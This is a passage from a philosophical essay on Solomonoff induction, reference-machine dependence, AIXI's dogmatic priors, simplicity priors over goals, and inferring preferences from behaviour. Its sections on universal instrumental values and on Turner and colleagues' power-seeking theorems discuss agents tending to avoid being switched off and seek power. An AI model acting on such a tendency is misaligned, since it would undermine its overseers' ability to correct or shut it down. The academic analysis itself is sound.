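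"Grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on one's vocabulary. Suppose someone grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue before 2030 and green afterwards. She would need the date to define "green", as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards.

In Solomonoff's theory, the reference machine serves as the vocabulary. Suppose the shortest programs for the two hypotheses have these lengths on two different machines.

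| | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" | Prior odds of green to grue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 20 bits | 30 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| Second machine | 30 bits | 20 bits | 1 to 1,024 |

The odds differ by a factor of about a million, which the invariance theorem would allow even if each compiler were only 10 bits long.

Evidence from before 2030 cannot bring the two agents closer. Under both hypotheses, each emerald looks green with probability 1, so by Bayes' rule each agent's odds stay the same even after a million emeralds. For the first emerald found after that date, one agent gives green a probability of 0.999 and the other gives it 0.001. The color of that emerald refutes one hypothesis, and the agents then agree.

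The error bound shows why supporters of the prior are not very worried by this. If emeralds stay green, the limit on total squared error is about 7 for the first agent and about 10 for the second, so the second agent's machine adds very little error over a lifetime of predictions. However, if she has to sign a contract in 2029 for emeralds to be mined in 2031, the contract may depend on the one prediction she gets wrong.

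Neth calls machines like the second one "gruesome". He argues that Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer a natural machine to a gruesome one, so it cannot explain why we should expect green emeralds. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi imagines a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On some convoluted machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door right now" is a very short program. With unlimited evidence, the friend would eventually agree with everyone else, but Matolcsi wants to know whether to open the door today. He is sure that something is wrong with the friend's estimate, but he can't use Solomonoff's prior to identify the mistake without first choosing a machine.

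Evidence corrects some eccentric priors much sooner. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a mixture of a universal prior and any computable hypothesis is itself a universal prior. The counter-inductive rule is computable, so an agent can give it almost all her weight, leave only 2^−100 for an ordinary universal prior, and still have a universal prior. If the ordinary part gives an endless run of 1s a weight of 2^−10, it will overtake the counter-inductive part after only thirty 1s, because the counter-inductive rule keeps predicting that the run will end. The grue hypothesis takes longer to overtake because it makes no wrong predictions before 2030.

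### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller tried to explain, without appealing to taste, why his second machine seems less natural than the ordinary one. The second machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, one could weight each machine by how often others imitate it by chance. The weighted average of all the priors would then not depend on any particular machine.

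Müller used a random walk to find the weights. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives a random bit. The machine then treats the rest of its input differently, so it has in effect become another machine. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk uses that bit, and then the process repeats. If the proportion of time spent at each machine settled to a positive value, these proportions would be the natural weights, wherever the walk started.

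He proved that they do not settle down. There is an endless chain of universal machines in which the nth machine turns into the next with a probability of 1 − 2^−n. The chance of following the whole chain from the beginning is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29

so the walk may wander off and never come back. In the long run, each machine's share of the time is zero.

A second proof explains the failure better. If we relabel every machine's outputs by some computable rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s, the relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did. A string must therefore have the same weight as its relabelled version. But different rules can turn any string into infinitely many others, which would all need the same positive weight, so the total would be infinite.

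Müller found that the walk does converge for some restricted, infinite sets of machines, and the resulting weights remove part of the arbitrariness. If such a set contains a version of each machine with 0s and 1s swapped, the weights no longer favour 10111 over 01000. But relabelling all the machines in the set produces another set that works just as well, so one has to choose a set instead of a machine.

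He concluded that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail too. The complexity of a box of gas, for example, depends on whether a physicist lists the particles' positions before or after their velocities. His argument relies on symmetry and doesn't prove that every possible method fails. It is convincing for any method that treats relabelled machines alike. Anyone proposing a method that treats them differently would need a reason to prefer one labelling, and nobody has found one that doesn't already rely on a preferred language.

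The probabilities also depend on what the strings record. Physicists usually look for simple laws that describe a whole universe, but Solomonoff's theory predicts one observer's data. Matolcsi points out that the program for his own observations has to contain both the laws of nature and his location. The prior therefore favours observers in places that are easy to specify, as well as simple laws. Applying it to whole universes instead would give different probabilities, even on the same machine.

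### Agents that never explore

Two predictors with different machines see the same data, but an agent that acts influences what it sees, so its prior may stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter studied this problem for AIXI, with rewards between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent opens one of two doors each day. The left door gives a reward of 0.5 and the right door would give 0.9, but the agent has only ever opened the left one. Its prior is a mixture of an ordinary universal prior and a "hell" hypothesis, with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of hell. Under the hell hypothesis, everything happens as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent keeps opening the left door. If it opens the right one, it receives no reward from then on.

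Both parts of the mixture make the same predictions about the left door, so opening it never changes the odds between them. The right door has an expected value of at most 1/101, even if the ordinary prior expects the best possible reward from it. The left door is worth about 0.5, so the agent opens the left door every day for ever.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that every computable policy has one that keeps AIXI following the policy as long as the expected reward stays above some small threshold. In a game that rewards correct predictions of binary digits, for example, AIXI could be stuck with a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cared only about its next reward would not get stuck, because threats about later rewards would not deter it.

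They also describe an indifference prior for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, m. The prior's machine uses the first m bits of every program to scramble the agent's actions. All scramblings are equally likely, so the agent believes its actions make no difference.

AIXI has no counterpart of the invariance theorem, because no constant limits how much an agent can lose through its choice of machine. The agents who disagree about emeralds will see the evidence in 2030 whatever they believe, but the agent with the two doors never runs the test. Two copies of AIXI with the same reward signal but different machines could therefore act differently forever, each correctly predicting the results of its own policy. Merging of opinions does not help them, because it requires shared evidence.

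One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter cite a method by Tor Lattimore (2013) whose performance approaches the best possible on average, whatever the machine. But the agent has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because its performance is then compared only with the best possible inside the trap. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine.

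Another suggestion is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter observe that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard machine. The restriction may not even exclude dogmatic priors. With odds of 100 to 1, the compiler in one direction needs at most 7 bits. The length of the other compiler depends mainly on the complexity of the standard machine and of the policy, and a policy such as "always open the left door" is very simple.

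### The assumption behind the proof of reliability

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Occam’s data-compressor*, reduces the mathematical case for Occam's razor to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Predictors of a certain type prefer simplicity.
2. Predictors of this type are reliable in essentially every case.
3. So predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable.

In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) argued that this does nothing to justify the razor. In Bayesian terms, the error bound requires only that the prior gives the true process some weight, not that it favors simplicity. For Solomonoff's prior, this means that the process must be computable. The proof therefore shows only that an agent who assumes a computable world will succeed in a computable world. In Sterkenburg's view, the apparent preference for simplicity is really this assumption of computability,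 which he calls effectiveness.

The charge of circularity seems right about reliability. A preference for short programs also means very little until someone specifies the machine that runs them. For any computable list of weights, one can design a universal machine on which a hypothesis with weight w has a program of about −log₂ w bits, plus a constant. An agent who prefers grue or believes in Bigfoot can therefore also claim to follow Occam's razor.

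Supporters can instead derive the razor from indifference between strings of bits, an argument that does not depend on reliability. But that derivation counts how many strings begin with each program, so it too needs a machine to determine which programs are short.

Sterkenburg later defended a different argument for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a 2025 paper in which he calls it "an honest epistemic justification" that does not assume the truth is simple. The argument comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule that fits a sample will predict new cases. Suppose a rule is wrong 10% of the time. The chance that it fits 100 random observations perfectly is about 1 in 38,000. In a list of 1,000 rules, the chance that any rule this bad fits all 100 observations is at most about 3%. With a list of a million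 rules, there is no such guarantee, so it is safer to choose a rule from a short list drawn up in advance.

This is a real advantage, but it depends on the length of the list, not its contents. A short list of gruesome rules protects equally well for samples from before 2030, and neither list protects against changes in the world after the sample is taken. The 2025 paper also says it is unclear how Occam's razor bears on decision-making in general.

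### Why approximations may never agree

The agents discussed so far use priors that nobody can calculate. Finding the shortest program for a string requires running all the shorter ones, but some never stop, and no general method can identify which. Supporters reply that an agent can approximate the prior, for instance by giving up on any program that runs too long. Solomonoff thought the exact version could still serve as a gold standard.

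Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the appeal to long-run agreement. He relies on a 1963 proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that for any computable prior, one can construct a sequence it fails to predict. The sequence starts with 0. Each later digit is 1 if the prior gives 1 a probability below 1/2 at that step, and 0 otherwise. The prior never gives the correct later digit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Yet the sequence is computable, because the prior is.

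For Laplace's rule, this procedure produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. After equal numbers of each digit, the rule gives 1/2 to both, and after an extra 0, it gives less than 1/2 to a 1. Laplace's rule never learns this simple pattern. Another computable prior can easily learn it, but that prior will fail on some other sequence.

Two computable approximations may therefore rule out different sequences, in which case the theorem on merging of opinions does not apply. Neth cites Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018), who show that if one prior rules out something to which a second gives positive probability, the second must also give positive probability to the two polarising. Two priors polarise if their greatest disagreement approaches 1 as they learn the same evidence. This can happen when the approximations use different machines, or different methods on the same machine.

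Supporters could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences. But that would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. They must therefore give up either guaranteed agreement or a prior that someone can use.

One reply is that an agent might have the exact prior and use approximations only to calculate and report its probabilities. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but he doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since anything it represents or acts on seems to be computable. It is also unclear, even for humans, what makes it true that an agent has a particular prior. Until someone explains this, the dilemma seems to hold for any prior meant to guide real agents.

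Choosing a better approximation will not remove the difficulty. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that very powerful computable predictors are necessarily complex. No short computable program can predict as well as Solomonoff's prior, so anyone who builds a powerful predictor has to add a lot of detail, and different people may add different details. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the criticism to the uncomputable prior itself. He presents Solomonoff's approach as an attempt to satisfy two computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalised version of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails.

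### Worlds that no program can produce

All versions of the prior leave out uncomputable worlds. Wei Dai asked what we should think if an advanced and trustworthy alien civilisation told us it had a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any given program will stop. No program can do this, so Solomonoff's prior assigns zero probability to the device always being right. Matolcsi uses the case to ask why anyone should be so certain before looking at the evidence.

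Excluding uncomputable worlds is awkward for people who defend the universal prior by appealing to Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an agent in total ignorance has no grounds for ruling out any computable world, it seems to have no grounds for ruling out uncomputable ones either.

In practice, an agent with Solomonoff's prior would soon trust most of the device's answers, although it would remain certain that the device will eventually make a mistake. Suppose the aliens let us check its answers for the first million programs. A program could reproduce all the answers if it were given the number of those million that eventually stop. It would run them all side by side until that many had stopped, then report that the rest never will. A number up to a million takes only about 20 bits to write down, so Solomonoff's prior gives the million correct answers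 a probability of roughly 2^−20, up to a constant factor, compared with 2^−1,000,000 for random guessing.

No prior can give every possible world a positive weight, because there are too many infinite sequences, so every agent has to leave out nearly all of them. An agent could add the worlds that a computer with a halting oracle could produce, but such a computer has its own halting problem, which a more powerful oracle could solve, and so on without end. One reason to stop at ordinary computation is that many independent definitions of it are equivalent. This makes it a natural category in mathematics, but it is not evidence about what the world is like.

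### Objectivity by degrees

Hutter's *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) calls Kolmogorov complexity "a universal objective measure". This is too strong if it means each hypothesis has one correct complexity. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some comparisons of complexity give the same result on every machine anyone is likely to use.

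Suppose the compilers between two machines have a combined length of 200 bits. If one hypothesis is 1,000 bits shorter than another on the first machine, it is at least 800 bits shorter on the second, so both machines favour it by an enormous factor. They can disagree about which of two hypotheses to favour only if the lengths differ by 200 bits or less, and shorter compilers would lower that limit.

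Choosing a poor machine may also do a predictor little harm. If an ordinary programming language needs a compiler of 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, to run programs written in another, the choice between them adds at most about 35,000 to the limit on total squared error. That increase is small if the predictor treats every moment of sight and hearing as data, though large if it makes only a few careful predictions a day.

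This kind of objectivity has limits. In the example, green and grue differ by only 10 bits, which is small enough for machines to disagree about which is simpler. Gruesome machines can also have short compilers between them, so their users would find many robust comparisons of their own. Rathmanner and Hutter looked for a way to call some machines more natural than others but, as Neth notes, did not reach a conclusion. Short compilers also do not protect an agent that acts from a dogmatic prior, which can need very few extra bits.

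Showing that the universal prior is unique would require conditions that select one machine, or a group of machines so similar that the choice hardly matters. People would have to be able to accept these conditions without already preferring the machines they select. Müller's symmetry argument shows that the conditions cannot treat relabelled machines alike. For agents that act, the result would also have to exclude dogmatic priors, and it would need a computable counterpart for real agents to use it.

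The most promising way to break the symmetry is to appeal to physics. Some universal machines are much easier to build than others, and perhaps any two machines built from a few simple parts have short compilers between them. A proof of this would give agents in our universe a good reason to use similar priors. But they learned their physics by induction, and in a universe with different laws, gruesome machines might be the easy ones to build.

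## Whether a simplicity prior over goals could pick out a goal

Suppose someone found a reference machine that every reasoner had to accept. The universal prior would then be unique, but it would still assign weights only to worlds, and agents who shared it could have any terminal goals. One way to close this gap is to weight goals by simplicity too. Each utility function U that a program can compute would have the weight 2^−K(U), where K(U) is the length of its shortest program, and an agent would rank each outcome o by the weighted average

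Ū(o) = Σ 2^−K(U) · U(o)

The best reason for using a simplicity prior over goals is impartiality. Anyone who starts from their own values, or from human values in general, starts from accidents of upbringing and evolution. An agent with no values yet might instead give every computable goal some weight and favour the simpler ones, as the universal prior does with hypotheses. A relativist could hardly dismiss the result as one group's standards, because no group's values would have gone into it.

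### Why the average settles so little

The simplest utility function gives every outcome the same number, such as 0, so an agent that adopted it would have no reason to do anything. Including it in the average doesn't change how outcomes are ranked, because it adds the same amount to each one. But programs only a little longer describe goals that nobody has, such as wanting the first digit of the world's history to be a 1, and the prior avoids favouring anyone's values partly by favouring goals like these.

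A more serious problem is that every goal has an opposite. If U counts statues, −U counts them as losses, and its program needs only an extra minus sign. Suppose the programs for U and −U are 20 and 21 bits long. U then has twice the weight of −U, so as shares of their combined weight they have 2/3 and 1/3. Their average is

(2/3) · U + (1/3) · (−U) = U/3

Most of the goal has cancelled out, and the sign of the remaining third depends on a coding convention. In a language that treats numbers as penalties unless they have a minus sign, −U would have the shorter program. The average would then be −U/3, and the agent would smash statues instead of making them.

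Hypotheses in Solomonoff's prior cannot cancel one another like this, because probabilities are never negative.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, study the same symmetry in a measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007 to score an agent by the total reward it can expect in each computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight:

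Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward. Since each environment has its own rewards, this is in effect an average over goals as well as worlds. The original rewards ranged from 0 to 1, but Alexander and Hutter also allow punishments, down to −1, so every environment has a counterpart in which rewards and punishments are swapped.

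Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a universal machine so that an environment and its counterpart with reversed rewards always have programs of the same length. Every program on the new machine must begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, the rest of the program runs as usual, and after NEG it runs with the sign of every reward reversed. They describe this as removing a bias, since positive numbers stand for rewards only by convention.

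On such a machine, an agent that confuses rewards with punishments scores the negative of what it would otherwise score, so an agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on its rewards scores 0. If it always presses the same button and earns 0.4 in one environment, it loses 0.4 in the counterpart, and these cancel because the two environments have the same weight.

An agent that acts on the average of all goals, with no information about which goal is right, is in the same position as an agent that ignores its rewards. On a symmetric machine, which favours neither a goal nor its opposite, all its policies tie at 0, so the average gives no guidance. This is awkward for anyone who wants to be impartial, because the symmetric machine seems the fairest choice. On another machine the average does give guidance, but that guidance depends on how the machine handles minus signs.

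### Comparing goals on one scale

Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 does not change the preferences it represents, but it makes that goal count 1,000 times as much in an average over goals. The average includes both versions because programs can compute both. A slightly longer program can multiply the function by a vastly larger number, so the average has no finite value, as with the unbounded utilities that de Blanc studied.

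To avoid this, one must first put all goals on a common scale, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. One could set each goal's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, so that fully satisfying any goal counts equally. Or one could give each goal the same standard deviation across all outcomes, so that no goal has more influence merely because its numbers vary more.

Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. A narrow goal assigns a value of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. A broad goal assigns 1 to 50 other outcomes and 0 to the rest. The narrow goal's program is one bit longer, so its weight is 1/3 and the broad goal's is 2/3. If all outcomes count equally, the standard deviations of the values are about 0.1 for the narrow goal and 0.5 for the broad one. To equalise them, we multiply the narrow goal's values by about 10 and the broad goal's by about 2.

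| | Both goals run from 0 to 1 | Both goals have a standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome the fussy goal favours | 0.33 | 3.35 |
| An outcome the easygoing goal favours | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Even if the goals and their weights stay the same, the agent's choice depends on the scale. Simplicity doesn't settle which of the two scales to use, since both take only a few lines to program.

### Why evidence does not correct the weights

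Evidence can often overcome an unusual prior over worlds but not unusual weights over goals, because a goal doesn't assign probabilities to observations. Someone watching a sculptor work can estimate how likely the sculptor would be to do this if he wanted statues, but she can't estimate how likely he would be to do it if statues were good without a premise connecting what is good with what happens.

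One such premise is that people who reflect carefully tend to want what is good. Their desires would then be evidence, and the agent could change its weights on goals. But the choice of goal would depend mostly on this premise rather than on the simplicity prior, and people with different values would disagree about whose reflection counts as careful. Without such a premise, the agent keeps its initial weights forever. Solomonoff's error bound also has no counterpart here, because nothing that happens would count as an error.

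### Averaging the best results instead

One can average over goals in another way, which does not cancel. Instead of asking how good an outcome is on average, one can ask how well an agent could do on average if it knew its own goal and pursued it as well as possible:

average of goals: the highest value, over policies, of Σ w(U) · V_U(π)

average of best results: Σ w(U) · (the highest value of V_U(π) over policies)

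where w(U) is the weight of a goal and V_U(π) is how well policy π serves it.

Suppose outcome x is worth 1 and outcome y is worth −1 under goal U, these values are reversed under goal −U, and each goal has a weight of 1/2. One room contains only x, and another contains both x and y. Averaging the two goals makes x and y both worth 0, so the rooms are equally good. If we instead average the best result available under each goal, the room with only x is still worth 0, but the room with both is worth 1, because an agent there can get what it wants under either goal.

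The average of best results therefore favours keeping options open, even when each goal and its opposite have the same weight. But this average applies to agents that already have goals or will have them by the time they choose. An agent that never finds out whether its goal is U or −U gains nothing from entering the larger room.

### Universal instrumental values

In 2008 a blogger known as Roko proposed to base an objective morality on what nearly all agents would find useful, which he called universal instrumental values. Richard Hollerith had proposed a similar idea, which he called goal system zero. It directed an agent to improve its knowledge of physics and cosmology and to make itself more secure and robust, for instance by sending machines away from Earth at a large fraction of the speed of light. Roko suggested that agents should want such things for their own sake, which goes beyond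 the usual claim that they are useful.

A reader of Roko's blog objected that agents with opposite goals would not want the same thing. If one agent wants to maximize suffering and another wants to maximize pleasure, each wants power for agents like itself and none for the other. Roko answered that he meant agents considered in isolation, each of which would reach the same idea of the right thing to do. This doesn't meet the objection, since the two shipwrecked sailors fight because they reach the same conclusion.

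Yudkowsky replied to Roko in *Invisible Frameworks*, published on 22 August 2008. He denied that any action is universally useful. Even for an action as simple as pressing a green button, one can describe a mind whose only goal is not to do it, so at most a large majority of minds would press the button. He also compared someone who values a means apart from its end to someone driving a car around aimlessly. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, his main point was that people who consider changing their morals always do so by their current standards. Someone impressed by how many agents want power is applying her own standard, that what many agents want is worth wanting.

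One reader thought Yudkowsky had already dealt with the proposal. He quoted a line, which he attributed to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, to the effect that a subgoal gains no special force within any particular goal system because many systems share it. Another reader noted that destroying all agents with different goals would often be useful, so by Roko's standard it might be right. Someone else answered that agents rarely do this because it takes too many resources. That may be true, but it doesn't answer anyone who thinks destroying them would be wrong even if it took few.

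### How common the common means are

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the first formal theory of what most goals would lead an agent to do. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, and its next state depends only on its current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. They asked which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

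Suppose an agent is at a fork. Going left leads to one state, in which it is switched off forever. Going right lets it choose between two other states and stay in either for as long as it likes. The agent cares about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. Going left is best in two of them, and going right is best in the other four.

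The general proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes left better, exchanging the reward of the state on the left with that of one state on the right produces a function that makes right better. Different starting functions give different results, so the functions that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" reward functions in this sense, counting all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

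They also defined a state's power as the average of the best results attainable from it:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, E is the average over reward functions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent cannot change it. If all rewards are independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the state of being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state on the right has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

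Turner and colleagues concluded that, in many environments, optimal agents would tend to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most look nothing like the game's usual score. The proofs cover agents that always make the best choice in a fully observable environment with finitely many states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the approach to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

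The results do not automatically carry over to a simplicity prior, because they give every assignment of rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments may be more likely than others. In the fork example, suppose an agent's goal is to reach one particular final state. If "be switched off" has a program 10 bits shorter than the program for either of the other two goals, the weights are 1,024 to 1 to 1, and going left is best with probability 99.8%. Whether simplicity favours keeping options open therefore depends on which states are easy to describe, which in turn depends on the reference machine.

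### Gallow's criticism

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow distinguished the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take. Whether it makes sense for an agent to acquire resources depends on what it would have to give up, and whether that counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

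Gallow represented an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to each possible world, and supposed that this function is sampled at random from all such functions. He assumed that every world has the same expected value, that values above and below the average are equally likely, and that the value of one world is independent of the value of another. In a single decision, for any acts A and B, such an agent is as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A.

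With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, an agent is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Gallow measured how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world that might result, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain result scores 1, and one that depends on a fair coin toss scores about 0.71. The expected utility of an act with a certain result varies more across sets of desires, so it is more often the highest and more often the lowest. In one of his examples, an agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

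He also found that an agent making a series of decisions tends to preserve its present desires and to prefer acts that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. For example, keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

Gallow's results are compatible with those of Turner and colleagues, since both include a tendency to keep options open. They differ mainly on how widely that tendency applies. Turner and colleagues let different actions lead to the same state, and their agents care only about which states they are in. Gallow thought real decisions are rarely like this, because an agent can also care about how it reaches a result. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than pause to acquire more computers.

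Simple goals also violate Gallow's assumptions. Someone who wants as many statues as possible gives similar values to worlds with similar numbers of statues, so the value of one world is a good guide to the value of others. More stone would help her in many situations. A simplicity prior might therefore restore some of the tendency to acquire resources. But wanting as few statues as possible is nearly as simple, and an agent with that goal may have no use for stone. Which effect is stronger would depend on the weights the prior gives to goals and on the situations the agents face.

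Another line of criticism concerns what it means for an act to promote a goal. One account is that the act makes the goal more likely, and a rival account is based on how well the act fits the goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that neither supports the dangerous kind of convergence that Bostrom feared.

### Whether a common means can become a common end

Suppose that nearly all agents do have a reason to keep their options open. An agent that came to want this for its own sake would go right at the fork, since that leaves two states to choose from. If staying in either state meant giving up the other, it would put off the choice for as long as it could. This would be odd, because an agent with an ordinary goal keeps its options open in order to use one of them, and this agent would no longer have that reason.

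A means can still become an end. One contributor to LessWrong pointed out that people enjoy food, sex and social status for their own sake, although natural selection favoured these desires because they helped our ancestors reproduce. He thought that an agent in a close-knit group might similarly come to value power for its own sake, as it gave more weight to what others wanted. These accounts explain how an agent's goals might change, but they don't show that the agent had a reason to change them or that its old goals were mistaken.

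An agent usually has a reason, by the standards of its old goal, to resist a change to that goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a statue-lover who starts to want power instead need not be irrational. The same is true if she starts to want gardens, so the argument permits the change without favouring any particular new goal.

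### Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour

Simplicity might help an observer infer what an agent already wants, even if it can't determine what the agent should want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity alone is not enough for this inference.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Together, R and p produce a policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the agent does in every situation. They suppose the observer knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would teach her nothing.

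Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. A man who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. An observer who assumes he is rational can rule out the first explanation, but people are not fully rational, so she has to work out their mistakes as well as their goals.

One would expect Occam's razor to help by ruling out contrived explanations. But some of the simplest explanations are useless:

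- The agent has no goals, and its planner follows the policy whatever the goals are.
- The agent's only goal is to do what the policy prescribes at each moment, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent's only goal is to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Given a program for the policy, each of these three explanations takes only a few more bits to describe. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because one can compute the policy from any planner and reward function that produce it. So on any reasonable machine, these three are among the simplest.

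Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation people would accept is more complex, because it has to specify which behaviour is a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of these people's goals has to specify how much of each price was due to the bias. People's judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions. If, for example, the useless explanations were 100 bits longer than the policy and the acceptable one were 10,000 bits longer, a simplicity prior would favour each useless explanation over the acceptable one by a factor of 2^9,900.

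They also prove that for every explanation there is another of similar complexity with the opposite goal. Suppose a planner p has the goal R, and let −p be the planner that treats every goal as its negation. Then −p with the goal −R produces the same policy as p with R, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, a woman who takes her umbrella whenever it rains may be a good planner who wants to stay dry, or she may want to get wet and always choose the action that serves this goal worst.

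### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo replied on LessWrong that the argument would also count against Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws. One could instead say that the universe began as an empty void and its only law is a list of everything that happens afterwards, or put the whole list into the initial conditions and say that the laws do nothing. If the shortest program for the events is available, these explanations are also nearly as simple as possible. Yet many people still think Occam's razor could in principle find the true laws.

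He also pointed out that the useless explanations are slightly longer than the shortest program for the policy. If that program itself works by combining the person's real goals with her real way of planning, the correct explanation is the simplest after all. It may be very complex, but so is human behaviour. It also contains information that the policy lacks, such as which actions are mistakes, but this doesn't make it longer than the shortest program, because any particular way of producing the policy contains some information that the policy lacks.

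Kokotajlo seems right that Armstrong and Mindermann have not closed this gap. They call their claim about the acceptable explanation a conjecture, and most of their support for it concerns how complex human judgments are, not whether a simpler program for the behaviour exists. But Kokotajlo also suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient. He thought the simplest account of a brain might have many parts that do not divide neatly into goals and planning, so people would have to debate which parts count as goals.

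In the discussion, Armstrong answered that two bits of information would rule out the three useless explanations, but others almost as bad would take their place. He also said that the negated explanation was enough to make his point. Kokotajlo asked whether this was equally an argument against Occam's razor in general, since one can add a pointless twist to any theory. He thought a search for simple theories would find the original theory before the version with the twist.

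This works only if one version is clearly the original. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a woman's behaviour gives each option a number and picks the highest. An equally natural program gives each option the opposite number and picks the lowest. If the numbers represent how good the options are for her, she plans well according to the first program and terribly according to the second. Reading the numbers as how bad the options are reverses this. Neither program specifies which reading is right, and any small difference in their lengths depends on the programming language.

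A modest premise, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, would settle which goals people have. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what someone wants and when she is making a mistake. Armstrong added that dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes seems simple to us because we already have a theory of how minds work. One could build that theory into the reference machine, but then the theory, rather than simplicity, would pick out the goals.

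Simplicity can be useful once such premises are in place. Kokotajlo imagined someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. He might care about the poor and have a long list of biases, or he might want people to think he cares. The second explanation is simpler, and it is persuasive because it assumes that he is reasonably good at getting what he wants.

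The comparison with physics also has a limit. Two theories that fit everything observed so far may make different predictions about the next emerald, which someone can then check. The two explanations of the umbrella carrier's behavior predict the same action in every possible situation, so we can predict what she will do without knowing which is true. But the difference matters a great deal to a friend who finds her umbrella on a rainy morning and has to decide whether to bring it to her or hide it.

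## Whether simplicity is evidence for a moral theory

We cannot update a simplicity prior over goals from experience, because no observation by itself is evidence for or against a goal. But someone who believes in moral truths, and who thinks people's moral intuitions are some evidence of those truths, can treat moral theories as hypotheses and ask whether the simpler of two theories is more likely to be true.

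Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence of truth for hypotheses of every kind. He argues that, other things being equal, the simplest explanation of some phenomena is the most likely to be true, and that we know this a priori. In the version that *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes, other things are equal only if the theories have the same scope, make the observations equally probable and fit equally well with background knowledge. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues that even then the simpler theory is not always more probable.

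"Simpler" can also mean several things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, a theory may be simpler because it posits fewer entities or causes, has fewer adjustable parameters, makes fewer extraneous assumptions or gives a more unified explanation.

### Why simpler curves predict better

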